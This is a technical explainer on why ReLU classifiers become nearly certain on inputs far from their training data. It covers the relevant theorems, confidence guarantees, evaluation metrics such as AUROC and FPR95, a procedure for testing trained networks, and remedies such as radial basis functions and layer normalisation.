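# Bounding a neural network's confidence on inputs far from its training data

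## What it means to bound confidence far from the data

A neural network classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes and gives each class a probability. Engineers train it on labelled examples, but some of the inputs it receives in use will be out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Examples include a street scene shown to a network trained on handwritten digits and the output of a broken sensor. The probabilities for such an input still add up to one, and the network often assigns nearly all of that total to a single class.

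Bounding confidence far from the data matters wherever a low probability triggers a fallback, such as a second sensor in a car or a doctor who checks a diagnosis. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for the most common kind of network, the probability of one class tends to 1 along almost every straight path away from the origin. Later researchers have tried to put a ceiling on that probability, but their theorems use "far" and "ceiling" in several senses.

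### From an input to a confidence

A simple example is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden units, and three classes. Each hidden unit applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. The first unit computes $\max(0, x_1)$ and the second computes $\max(0, x_2)$. These two values are the scores for classes 1 and 2, and the score for class 3 is always 0. The scores are called logits before they are converted into probabilities. For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the logits are $(2, 1, 0)$.

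The softmax function turns logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}$$

Here the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.67. With K classes, the confidence is always at least 1/K, which is one third here. A two-class network usually has a single logit $f$ and applies the sigmoid $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ instead of softmax, so its confidence is $\sigma(|f|)$.

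A ReLU network's only nonlinearities are piecewise linear, so it divides the input space into finitely many linear regions and applies a single affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) on each. The toy network has four regions, the quadrants of the plane, and all four are outer regions that extend to infinity. In larger networks, most of the boundaries between regions serve to fit the data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that nothing prompts further boundaries beyond the data. The network therefore keeps applying whatever function held at the edge of the data.

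In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) use a worst-case argument to derive 1/K as the target confidence far from the training data. If the true label probabilities outside the training domain could be anything, then the uniform prediction, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K, has the smallest worst-case loss under a family of scoring rules that includes the logarithmic and Brier scores. The assumption is pessimistic, and they concede that it does not always fit. For example, a network that has a class for trucks should not give a uniform prediction for a pickup truck.

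### Far away, and from where

Most of the theorems define a far-away input as δx, where $x$ is a fixed input and δ is a large scaling factor. The asymptotic confidence is the value that the confidence at δx approaches as δ grows. For the toy network and $x = (2, 1)$, δ = 5 gives the logits $(10, 5, 0)$ and a confidence of 0.993. At δ = 10 the confidence is 0.99995.

This calculation does not use the training data. The confidence depends on the gap between the largest logits, which depends on how far the input lies from a boundary between classes. Along the diagonal, where $x_1 = x_2$ and classes 1 and 2 tie, the confidence approaches one half as the input moves farther out.

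The path also depends on where the origin is. Suppose the training data of the toy network cluster around the point $(3, 3)$. Scaling $(2, 1)$ by 5 about the origin leads to $(10, 5)$. An engineer who first centres the data by subtracting the mean sees the same input as $(-1, -2)$, and scaling that by 5 leads to $(-2, -7)$ in the original coordinates. There all three logits are zero and the confidence is one third. The same network is therefore nearly certain on one path and completely uncertain on the other, though both start from the same input. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, assume that the data lie near the origin, and note that centring and rescaling can always ensure this. Anyone who applies such a theorem to a network trained on uncentred data should check which point the scaling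 starts from.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. If each pixel must lie between 0 and 1, scaling up an image soon pushes some values outside that range, so the result is no longer a valid image. Networks can still be highly confident on unfamiliar images within the range.

### Four kinds of promise

Write $c(x)$ for the confidence at $x$, and $b$ for some number below 1. The published guarantees then take one of four logical forms.

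| Promise | Statement | Test at finite distance |
|---|---|---|
| Limit below 1 | For every $x$, the limit of $c(\delta x)$ as δ → ∞ is at most $b$ | Cannot settle it |
| Limit equal to 1/K | For every $x \neq 0$, the limit of $c(\delta x)$ as δ → ∞ is 1/K | Cannot settle it |
| Ceiling beyond a stated distance | $c(x) \le b$ for every $x$ at least $r$ away from all training points, with $r$ given as a number | One counterexample refutes it |
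| Ceiling over a region | $c(x) \le b$ for every $x$ in a stated set | One counterexample refutes it |

In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved that confidence has a limit $b$ below 1 for two-class ReLU networks with a probability distribution over their weights. A limit of 0.999 is also below 1, so the value of $b$ matters as much as its existence. For networks without bias terms (the constants added in each layer), they also proved that the confidence stays at or below its limit from some finite δ onwards, but the theorem does not give that δ. Measuring a higher confidence at δ = 50 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, because the threshold could be 51.

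The same three researchers' infinite-feature method has the stronger limit of 1/K for any number of classes K. Both results concern a closed-form approximation to the network's averaged probability, so they do not strictly cover a deployed system that computes the average another way.

Even a limit of 1/K in every direction does not logically rule out confident predictions arbitrarily far out, because the distance at which the confidence drops may differ between directions. For example, a classifier on the plane could have confidence 0.99 inside the curved strip where $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2$ lies between $x_1^2$ and $x_1^2 + 1$, and confidence 1/K everywhere else. A ray from the origin with slope $m$ stays outside the strip once $x_1$ exceeds $m$, so the limit is 1/K on every ray. But the strip extends forever, so there are points with confidence 0.99 at arbitrarily large distances. The example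 is artificial, and a ReLU network could not reproduce the parabola exactly.

A ceiling beyond a stated distance rules this out. Hein and colleagues proved one for radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training points. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as the distance $r$ to the nearest training point satisfies

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

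where γ sets how fast the bumps decay and $A$ is the largest total difference between the output weights of two classes. With γ = 1, A = 10, K = 3 and ε = 0.05, the distance comes to 2.07, and beyond it every probability lies between 0.28 and 0.38. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, proved a result of the same form for ReLU networks that they combined with a model of how the inputs are distributed.

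The distance at which a theorem starts to apply can exceed the size of the input domain. Two greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, can differ by at most 28 in Euclidean distance. If the theorem starts to apply at a distance of 40, it can be true but covers none of these images.

A ceiling over a region avoids this problem, because the region can lie inside the pixel range. Meinke and Hein proved a ceiling that holds for every input in a ball around a chosen point and is computed from the ball's radius. This ceiling applies only inside the ball, where a limit guarantees nothing, so *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) proves the two guarantees separately.

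### Distributions over weights and over functions

Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single setting of the weights. Several of the remedies replace it by a Gaussian, or normal, distribution over the weights, which has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. (The Laplace approximation is one recipe for obtaining it from a trained network.) Consider a two-class classifier with the single logit $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and let

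$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two weights, and the off-diagonal entry is their covariance. The covariance is positive, so $w_2$ tends to be above its mean when $w_1$ is. At $x = (2, 1)$ the logit has mean 3 and variance $x^\top \Sigma x = 3.7$. The point estimate μ alone gives a confidence of $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. Averaging the sigmoid over the whole distribution gives about 0.87, because some plausible weights put the input much closer to the boundary or across it.

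An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. This Σ sends $(1, 1)$ to $(0.8, 0.8)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(0.2, -0.2)$, so its eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. For any input $x$, the variance of the logit therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.8 times the squared length of $x$, which at $(2, 1)$ means between 1 and 4. An upper bound on confidence that holds in every direction must hold in the direction where the variance grows most slowly, so the bounds contain the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$.

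Singular values do a similar job for matrices that are not symmetric, or not even square. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 3 and 5, but it stretches the direction $(1, 1)$ by 6.71 and the direction $(1, -1)$ by only 2.24. Those two factors are its singular values, and no vector is stretched by less than the smaller one. This reading of the smallest singular value fails for a matrix with more columns than rows, which always flattens some direction to zero. For such a wide matrix the smallest singular value is the least stretching factor of its transpose.

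A Gaussian process applies the same idea to functions instead of weights. It is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal, with a covariance that depends on the inputs. Suppose every value has mean 0 and variance 1, and two values have covariance $e^{-d^2/2}$ when their inputs are a distance $d$ apart in the plane. If the function is known to equal 2 at $(0, 0)$, then at $(0.3, 0.4)$, half a unit away, its expected value becomes 1.76 and its variance falls to 0.22. At $(0, 3)$ the expected value is 0.02 and the variance is still almost 1. With this kind of covariance, uncertainty returns to its starting level away from the data without any added mechanism, which is why several methods put a Gaussian process at the output of a network.

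### The two Jacobians

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and two different ones appear in this literature. We can illustrate both with a small network whose only logit is $v \max(0, w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)$, with $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = 2$ and $v = 3$. Where the hidden unit is active, the logit's slope with respect to the input is $u = (v w_1, v w_2) = (3, 6)$.

The parameter Jacobian holds the derivatives of this slope with respect to the weights. With one column each for $w_1$, $w_2$ and $v$, it is

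$$J = \frac{\partial u}{\partial \theta} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its singular values are 3 and 3.74. It is a wide matrix, so there are changes of the weights that leave the slope alone to first order; raising $w_1$ by a little, $w_2$ by twice as much, and lowering $v$ by three times as much is one. But the transpose stretches every input direction by at least 3, so uncertainty about the weights reaches the logit whichever way the input moves. In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues use the smallest singular value of this matrix in their bound. Their infinite-feature paper also has a matrix called $J$, but it holds derivatives of the logits themselves at one particular input.

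The input Jacobian holds the derivatives of a network's features, the values in its hidden layers, with respect to the input. For the single feature $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2)$, it is the row $(1, 2)$ wherever the feature is positive, so the feature is flat along the direction $(2, -1)$. The inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(201, -99)$ are about 224 units apart but share the feature value 3, a problem known as feature collapse. An output layer that receives only this feature must give both inputs the same output. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2021) constructs such pairs by following the flat directions of the input Jacobian. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) lists a training penalty on the Jacobian's size among the ways to prevent such pairs.

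### What the usual scores measure

Experiments summarise confidence in three main ways. Mean maximum confidence (MMC) is the average confidence over a test set. Of the three, it is the closest to what the theorems are about, but an average can hide a minority of inputs with dangerously high confidence. For example, if a ten-class network has confidence 0.1 on ninety inputs and 1.0 on ten, its MMC is only 0.19.

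AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random in-distribution input above a random out-of-distribution one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a network has confidence 0.9999 on every familiar input and 0.999 on every unfamiliar one, its AUROC is perfect, but its confidence on unfamiliar inputs has no useful upper bound. Ordinary networks rank inputs fairly well. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published AUROC values for plain softmax confidence from experiments of 2017 to 2020, and many were around 90%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which proposed that score as a detector, warned that the softmax probability is misleading when read on its own as a measure of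 confidence. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard reference point for detectors.

A deployed detector works at one threshold, and FPR95 measures its errors at the threshold that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass. It is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that also pass. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, reported a fall in FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on one pair of image collections. A detector can score well on AUROC but poorly on FPR95. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by reinforcement learning, several detectors had useful AUROC values for some kinds of anomaly but high false-positive rates overall, although the same detector was best on both measures for eight of the nine kinds.

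Papers also disagree about which inputs count as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the definition just given, while *MorphSNN* (2026) sets the threshold so that it catches 95% of out-of-distribution inputs, then counts the familiar inputs wrongly rejected. The two numbers measure different things, so a table that mixes them can't be used to compare methods.

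Calibration is another separate property. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. Gillis and Trappenberg find that calibration on ordinary test data only weakly predicts behaviour once the inputs shift. Temperature scaling, the standard way to improve calibration, shows why. It divides all logits by a constant T chosen on held-out data from the training distribution. In the toy network at the start, dividing the logits by 2 has the same effect as halving δ. The confidence rises more slowly along the path but still tends to 1.

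A calibrated classifier can also be useless. Liu and colleagues point out that a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall class frequencies is perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common classes, it returns 0.1 for each class on every input. This predictor also satisfies all four guarantees in the table, so anyone reporting a confidence guarantee should also report the classifier's accuracy and confidence on ordinary test data.

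## Checking whether a network becomes certain with distance

The toy network with two hidden units reached a confidence of 0.99995 at δ = 10. In a trained network with millions of weights, each logit also becomes a straight-line function of δ far enough along any path δx, so we can read the asymptotic confidence from the slopes of those lines.

### Why every path ends in one linear region

A ReLU multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0. For a given input, a layer of ReLUs therefore acts like a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that marks which units are on. If a network has two hidden layers, weight matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$, and diagonal matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, its logits are

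$$f(x) = Vx + a, \qquad V = W_3 \Sigma_2 W_2 \Sigma_1 W_1$$

where the vector $a$ collects the contributions of the biases. The slope matrix $V$ has one row per class, and it stays the same until some unit switches on or off. Hein and colleagues note that convolutions, residual connections, and average and max pooling all fit this form. So does the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of zero. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, point out that $V$ is simply the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, so standard automatic differentiation can compute it.

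For a fixed pattern of active units, the condition that a given unit is on is a linear inequality in $x$. Each linear region is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, so it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite.

These two facts prove Lemma 3.1 of Hein and colleagues, that every path δx eventually enters one region and stays there. If the path left a region and later came back, then by convexity the whole stretch in between would lie inside the region, so the path could not have left it. The path therefore visits each region at most once, and since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one.

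### The theorem and its proof

Hein and colleagues proved (Theorem 3.1) that if no region's slope matrix in a ReLU network has two identical rows, then for almost every $x$, the probability of one class at $\delta x$ tends to 1 as $\delta$ goes to infinity.

The proof works in the last region on the path. If the rows of $V$ are $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the logit of class $k$ there is $\delta \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where the angle brackets denote the dot product. Let $k^*$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Another class $l$ can tie with it only if $\langle v_{k^*} - v_l, x \rangle = 0$. Because the two rows differ, the inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume. There are only finitely many regions and pairs of classes, so all these hyperplanes together still have zero volume, and "almost every" $x$ means every $x$ outside them. (The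 diagonal of the toy network, where the confidence tended to one half, is one of the exceptions.)

For any other $x$, class $k^*$ has the steepest logit, and its probability is

$$p_{k^*}(\delta x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{-(g_l \delta + h_l)}}, \qquad g_l = \langle v_{k^*} - v_l, x \rangle > 0, \qquad h_l = a_{k^*} - a_l$$

As δ grows, every exponential goes to zero and the probability goes to 1. The constants $h_l$ can delay this but can't prevent it.

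Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, proved a converse that holds for any softmax classifier, with or without ReLUs. Confidence can tend to 1 only if the gap between the winning logit and every other logit grows without limit, so that gap is the quantity to measure.

### Why a temperature or a rejection threshold does not help

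Suppose the gap in a two-class network starts at zero and grows by 0.3 per unit of δ. At δ = 10 the gap is 3 and the confidence is 0.95. At δ = 30 the gap is 9 and the confidence is 0.9999. With more classes, the confidence rises a little more slowly. With ten classes and the nine classes below the top one tied, it is 0.69 at δ = 10 and 0.999 at δ = 30.

Dividing the logits by a temperature of 3 makes the gap grow by 0.1 per unit of δ instead of 0.3. The confidence then reaches 0.95 at δ = 30 and 0.9999 at δ = 90, and its limit is still 1. A much larger temperature would keep the confidence down over a longer distance, but it would also lower the confidence on familiar inputs. To keep the confidence below 0.95 out to δ = 1000, where the original gap is 300, the temperature has to exceed 102. The confidence on a familiar input with a gap of 6 would then drop from 0.998 to 0.51.

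A rejection threshold has the same weakness. A system that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.95 will accept everything on this path beyond δ = 10, and raising the threshold to 0.9999 only moves that point to about 31. Hein and colleagues add that the detector of Liang, Li and Srikant, which combines a temperature with a small change to the input, first moves the input towards higher confidence.

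They conclude that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot identify these inputs as out-of-distribution. This is right for the softmax probabilities, but too broad if the output includes the logits. The logits keep growing after the probabilities have levelled off, so a rule that rejects abnormally large gaps between logits could catch an input that is far enough away. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but such a rule would still miss inputs at moderate distances, where the gap looks normal.

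### When rows of the slope matrix coincide

The theorem requires the rows of $V$ to be different. A network can break this condition by having constant output in one outer region and still work well elsewhere, though Hein and colleagues call it "hardly imaginable" that a normally trained network would break it unless its output is constant anyway. In the toy network, both hidden units are off when both coordinates are negative, so $V$ is zero and the logits are constant over that quadrant.

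The same thing happens in a large class of ordinary networks. Take a fully connected ReLU network whose first hidden layer has no more units than the input has coordinates, and suppose that the weight vectors $w_i$ of these units are linearly independent. The equations $\langle w_i, x \rangle = -1$ then have a common solution $x$. Along δx, every unit in the first layer eventually switches off, and the logits stop changing. A digit classifier with 784 pixels and 100 hidden units has such directions if its weight vectors are independent. Taken literally, then, the condition fails quite often. (A leaky ReLU, or a connection that skips the first layer, would defeat this construction.)

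These directions are usually rare, though. *Local and global topological complexity measures OF ReLU neural network functions* (2022) gives a lower bound for networks with random weights. A given point lies in a region of constant output with probability at least $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the number of units in the last hidden layer. The bound is about one in a thousand for 10 units and about $3 \times 10^{-151}$ for 500. The true probability could be higher, and training changes the weights, so the bound is a reason to measure a narrow network rather than assume it is fine.

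Hein and colleagues also note that a region with identical rows invalidates the result only for paths that end in that region. Even there, identical rows matter only if they belong to the logits that grow fastest along the path. In the toy network, if $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, classes 1 and 3 both have a zero row, but class 2 has the row $(0, 1)$, so its probability still tends to 1.

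A network can also be confident when its output is constant. If the biases give three classes the logits $(4, 0, 0)$, the confidence is 0.96 at every distance.

### Running the test on a trained network

The proof translates into a test that needs only the network and some inputs.

1. Choose the paths. Scale ordinary test inputs about the origin that the network sees after preprocessing, and add random directions, plus any single coordinate that can grow large in use.
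2. Evaluate the network at δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and record all the logits. Probabilities are not enough: in single-precision arithmetic, a two-class confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17.
3. Find the last point at which a hidden unit switches on or off.
4. Beyond that point, compute the slope of every logit from two values of δ, or multiply $V$ by $x$. If one slope is strictly the largest, the confidence tends to 1.
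5. Work out the δ at which the confidence crosses the system's threshold, and compare it with the largest inputs that the system could receive.

The third step is easy to skip, and skipping it can reverse the result. Consider a path on which the single logit of a two-class network is

$$0.3 \max(0, \delta) - 0.5 \max(0, \delta - 40)$$

The confidence climbs to 0.99999 at δ = 40, where the second unit switches on, then falls to 0.5 at δ = 100. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the network becomes uncertain with distance. But the logit keeps falling, and by δ = 150 the network's confidence in the other class is 0.99995.

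*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm called ExactLine that works layer by layer to split a line segment into the exact pieces on which a network is affine. The tester must also check that nothing changes beyond the end of the segment. Within a region, the input to each hidden unit is a straight-line function of δ, so the tester can compute where each input next crosses zero, jump past the nearest crossing, and repeat until no crossings remain ahead. (Max pooling needs the same check for the values it compares.) Lemma 3.1 guarantees that this process ends. In the example, the second unit's input is −20 at δ = 20 and rises with slope 1, so it crosses zero at δ = 40. After that, both inputs are positive and rising, and the path has reached its outer region.

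A unit can switch on or off without changing the slope. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that neighbouring activation patterns can share one affine function when an entire layer is off. A slope that stays constant over several doublings of δ is therefore weaker evidence than a list showing that no unit has a crossing ahead.

Hein and colleagues ran a simpler version in 2018. They took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor δ at which each network reached a confidence of 0.999. They also clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range and counted how many still received a confidence above 0.95. The networks were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), or small photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100).

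| Training images | Median δ for confidence 0.999 | Share above 0.95 after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Training on noise images raised the MNIST median to 3 × 10¹⁵, but the theorem still applies to the resulting network.

In 2024 Rashid and colleagues tested much farther out, at δ = 10,000. They scaled noise images, and also moved noise images 10,000 units in a random direction. On these inputs, ordinary networks trained on five image collections had an FPR95 between 99.4% and 100%. Networks that were also trained to give uniform predictions on a collection of unrelated images did somewhat better in a few cases (57% for scaled noise on MNIST) but mostly failed too.

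An ordinary extra class for unfamiliar inputs adds one row to $V$, so it has the highest score on some paths but not others. On MNIST, networks with this class accepted none of the scaled noise images but 99.9% of the inputs in random directions. This may be partly because noise images have only positive pixel values, so any two of them are about 41 degrees apart, while two random directions in a space of this size are nearly at right angles. Testing with scaled noise alone therefore covers only a narrow cone of paths.

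The outcome also depended on the training run. For CIFAR-10, the average acceptance rate over five runs was 20% for scaled noise and 40% for random directions, with error bars of 20 and 24.5 points. These numbers would result if one run in the first case and two in the second accepted every input while the others accepted none. If one trained copy of a network passes the test, that is poor evidence that the next copy will, so it makes sense to repeat the test after each retraining.

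Ulmer and Cinà proved that the confidence of an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several networks, approaches a fixed value far from the data, provided that no member's slope matrix has a zero entry in the outer region. Under the same condition, the entropy of its predictions, the variance between members, and the mutual information between predictions and weights also approach fixed values. When each member becomes certain of one class, the ensemble's confidence approaches the share of members that choose the most common class. If five members split three to two, it approaches 0.6, and if all five agree, it approaches 1.

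### When only some of the inputs grow

In many applications, a single input coordinate can leave the range of the training data, so multiplying a whole input by 10,000 is less artificial than it may seem. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) predicts the stage of a patient's disease from a brain scan and a date. Its training data come from 2005 to 2008, and part of its test data from 2016 to 2025. The scan stays within its usual range while the date moves steadily away from the training data.

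Hoffmann and Klein extend the theorem to this case. The features that stay fixed contribute a constant to each unit in the first layer, so one can add that constant to the unit's bias. This leaves a smaller ReLU network that takes only the growing features as input, and the original theorem applies to it. They write that on both synthetic and real data, the predictions reach their limit only a few years beyond a patient's recorded history.

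But their corollary needs a stronger condition than the one they state. They assume that no two rows of the complete slope matrix are identical, but the smaller network has only the columns for the growing features, and rows that differ in the complete matrix can be identical in those columns. The simplest counterexample is a network whose output doesn't depend on the date, so its confidence is the same in 2008 and in 2108. Ulmer and Cinà had already proved a version for a single growing coordinate, and they explicitly assume that the entries in its column of $V$ all differ and that $V$ has no zeros. A tester should inspect that column. In their example with two-dimensional data, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry somewhere in $V$, and all of these points were in one outer region.

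### Inputs and networks outside the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to valid images, because their pixel values are bounded, yet nearly all the clipped images in the table above received a confidence above 0.95. At δ = 8, roughly the median for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about seven eighths of the red, green and blue values to their maximum, producing bright, speckled images that nobody would mistake for photographs. A tester can only discover this high confidence by trying such images.

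Other unfamiliar inputs have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on inputs such as corrupted photographs, sketches, and reviews from a different source. The more easily a separate small model could tell the test inputs from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, which for classifiers is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the hidden layers, where unfamiliar inputs line up poorly with the weight matrices and produce smaller features, so the biases dominate the output. Exceptions included adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to mislead the network.

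This is compatible with the theorem because Kang and colleagues did not scale their inputs towards infinity. Scaling makes the features larger, whereas rotating a digit or adding noise made them smaller in the later layers. *Exactness at Inference* gives the further reason that softmax probabilities are bounded and so cannot diverge, but this does not rule out the failure in question, which is a probability that converges to 1. The constant is also not always a cautious prediction. If 95% of the patients in a training set are healthy, a network that falls back on class frequencies will classify an unreadable scan as healthy with 0.95 confidence.

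Text and other discrete inputs can't be scaled. A language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so doubling a token has no meaning. Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete features as an open problem and suggest directly comparing the training distribution with the new one.

The theorem does not apply to networks with certain kinds of layer. Layer normalisation keeps the logits bounded, as Rashid and colleagues point out, but batch normalisation does not, because a trained network applies it as a fixed affine map. Sigmoid hidden units level off, so the logits approach constants and the asymptotic confidence stays below 1, though it can be very close. *Exactness at Inference* describes a sigmoid network, trained to compute $x^2$ between −3 and 3, whose output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A logit gap of 20 would give a two-class confidence within about two billionths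 of 1.

Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is standard in transformers. *Exactness at Inference* measured 15 small GELU networks trained on the same function, and the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions. The other levelled off on one side because all of its hidden units happened to have positive input weights. These networks have a single input and perform regression, so the results don't establish how a large classifier behaves. A GELU network has no sharp region boundaries to search for, but a tester can still double δ repeatedly and check whether the slopes of the logits approach constant values.

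## Changing the output layer or normalising the features

A classifier can become certain along a path only if the gap between its top logit and every other logit grows without limit. An engineer can stop this growth while keeping a single set of weights by making the logits fade with distance from the training data, normalising the features so that the logits stay bounded, or adding an extra class whose logit outgrows the rest.

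### Logits that fade with distance

A radial basis function network with $N$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ computes the logit of class $k$ as

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Each training point carries a bump of height 1, and the coefficients $\alpha_{kl}$ set how much each bump counts for each class. Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues is the ceiling that the first section quoted for these networks. Let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_l |\alpha_{jl} - \alpha_{kl}|$ over all pairs of classes. If $x$ is at least $r$ away from every training point, no bump exceeds $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at $x$, so no two logits differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. The theorem requires $r$ to be large enough that

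$$A e^{-\gamma r^2} \le \log(1 + K\varepsilon)$$

The probability of class $k$ is $1 / \sum_j e^{f_j - f_k}$. Every term in that sum now lies between $1/(1+K\varepsilon)$ and $1+K\varepsilon$, so the probability is at most $(1+K\varepsilon)/K = 1/K + \varepsilon$ and, by a similar step, at least $1/K - \varepsilon$.

With K = 10, ε = 0.01, A = 20 and γ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0953 and the condition becomes $r \ge 2.31$. Beyond that distance, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 in every direction. The proof doesn't depend on how the coefficients were found, so anyone can recompute the distance from a trained network. $A$ is a sum over all training points and can be large, but it affects the distance only through its logarithm. If 60,000 points contributed 20 each, the distance would rise from 2.31 to 4.04.

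The formula has no bias terms, and adding them breaks the guarantee. Once the bumps have decayed, the biases alone determine the probabilities, so biases of $(4, 0, 0)$ would again give a confidence of 0.96 at every distance.

### Why this is hard to use on raw images

The same inequality limits where the network can be confident. For a confidence of 0.9 with ten classes, the top logit must exceed at least one other by $\log 81 = 4.39$ or more. With A = 20 and γ = 1, that is possible only within 1.23 units of a training point. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 moves it 2.8 units, and the same change moves a 224 by 224 colour photograph 38.8 units.

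A smaller γ widens the bumps, but a wider bump can also cover images that don't show the digit. Suppose a training image shows the digit 1 as a white stroke, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide, on black. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. Deleting the stroke changes only 20 pixels, a distance of 4.5. The blank image is closer to the training image than the shifted digit is, so a bump wide enough to cover the shifted digit also covers the blank image. For the network to reach 0.9 confidence at a distance of 6.3 with A = 20, γ can be at most 0.038, and the guarantee of near-uniform probabilities then starts only at a distance of 11.9.

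The theorem is sound, but pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an image is familiar. Distances between learned features can be a better measure, but using them introduces the risk of feature collapse. Hein and colleagues described a comparable theorem for neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Bounded features and the ceiling they give

Layer normalisation takes the values $z_1, \dots, z_d$ of a layer's $d$ units, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The values $(1, 3, 5)$ become $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$, and so do $(1000, 3000, 5000)$. The squares of the normalised values always add up to $d$, so the feature vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ however large the input was. (Practical versions add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which can only shorten the vector.)

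Suppose the output layer follows directly and has no biases. Let $\varphi$ be the feature vector, with length at most $R$, and let $w_k$ be the weight vector of class $k$. If no two class weight vectors are more than $W$ apart, then

$$f_k - f_j = \langle w_k - w_j, \varphi \rangle \le RW$$

for every pair of classes. Putting the largest possible gap into the softmax gives

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-(f_k - f_j)}} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-RW}}$$

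This ceiling holds for every input and can be computed from the trained weights alone. But it can be very weak. With $K = 10$ and $RW = 10$, it is 0.9996. If there are biases, the largest difference between them adds to $RW$ and raises the ceiling.

Lowering $RW$ does not solve the problem, because the ceiling applies to familiar inputs as well. With ten classes, a ceiling of 0.5 requires $RW = \log 9 = 2.2$, which limits confidence to 50% on every input. For the network to reach 0.99 on a clear photograph, $RW$ must be at least 6.8, and the bound then also allows 0.99 on a far-away input.

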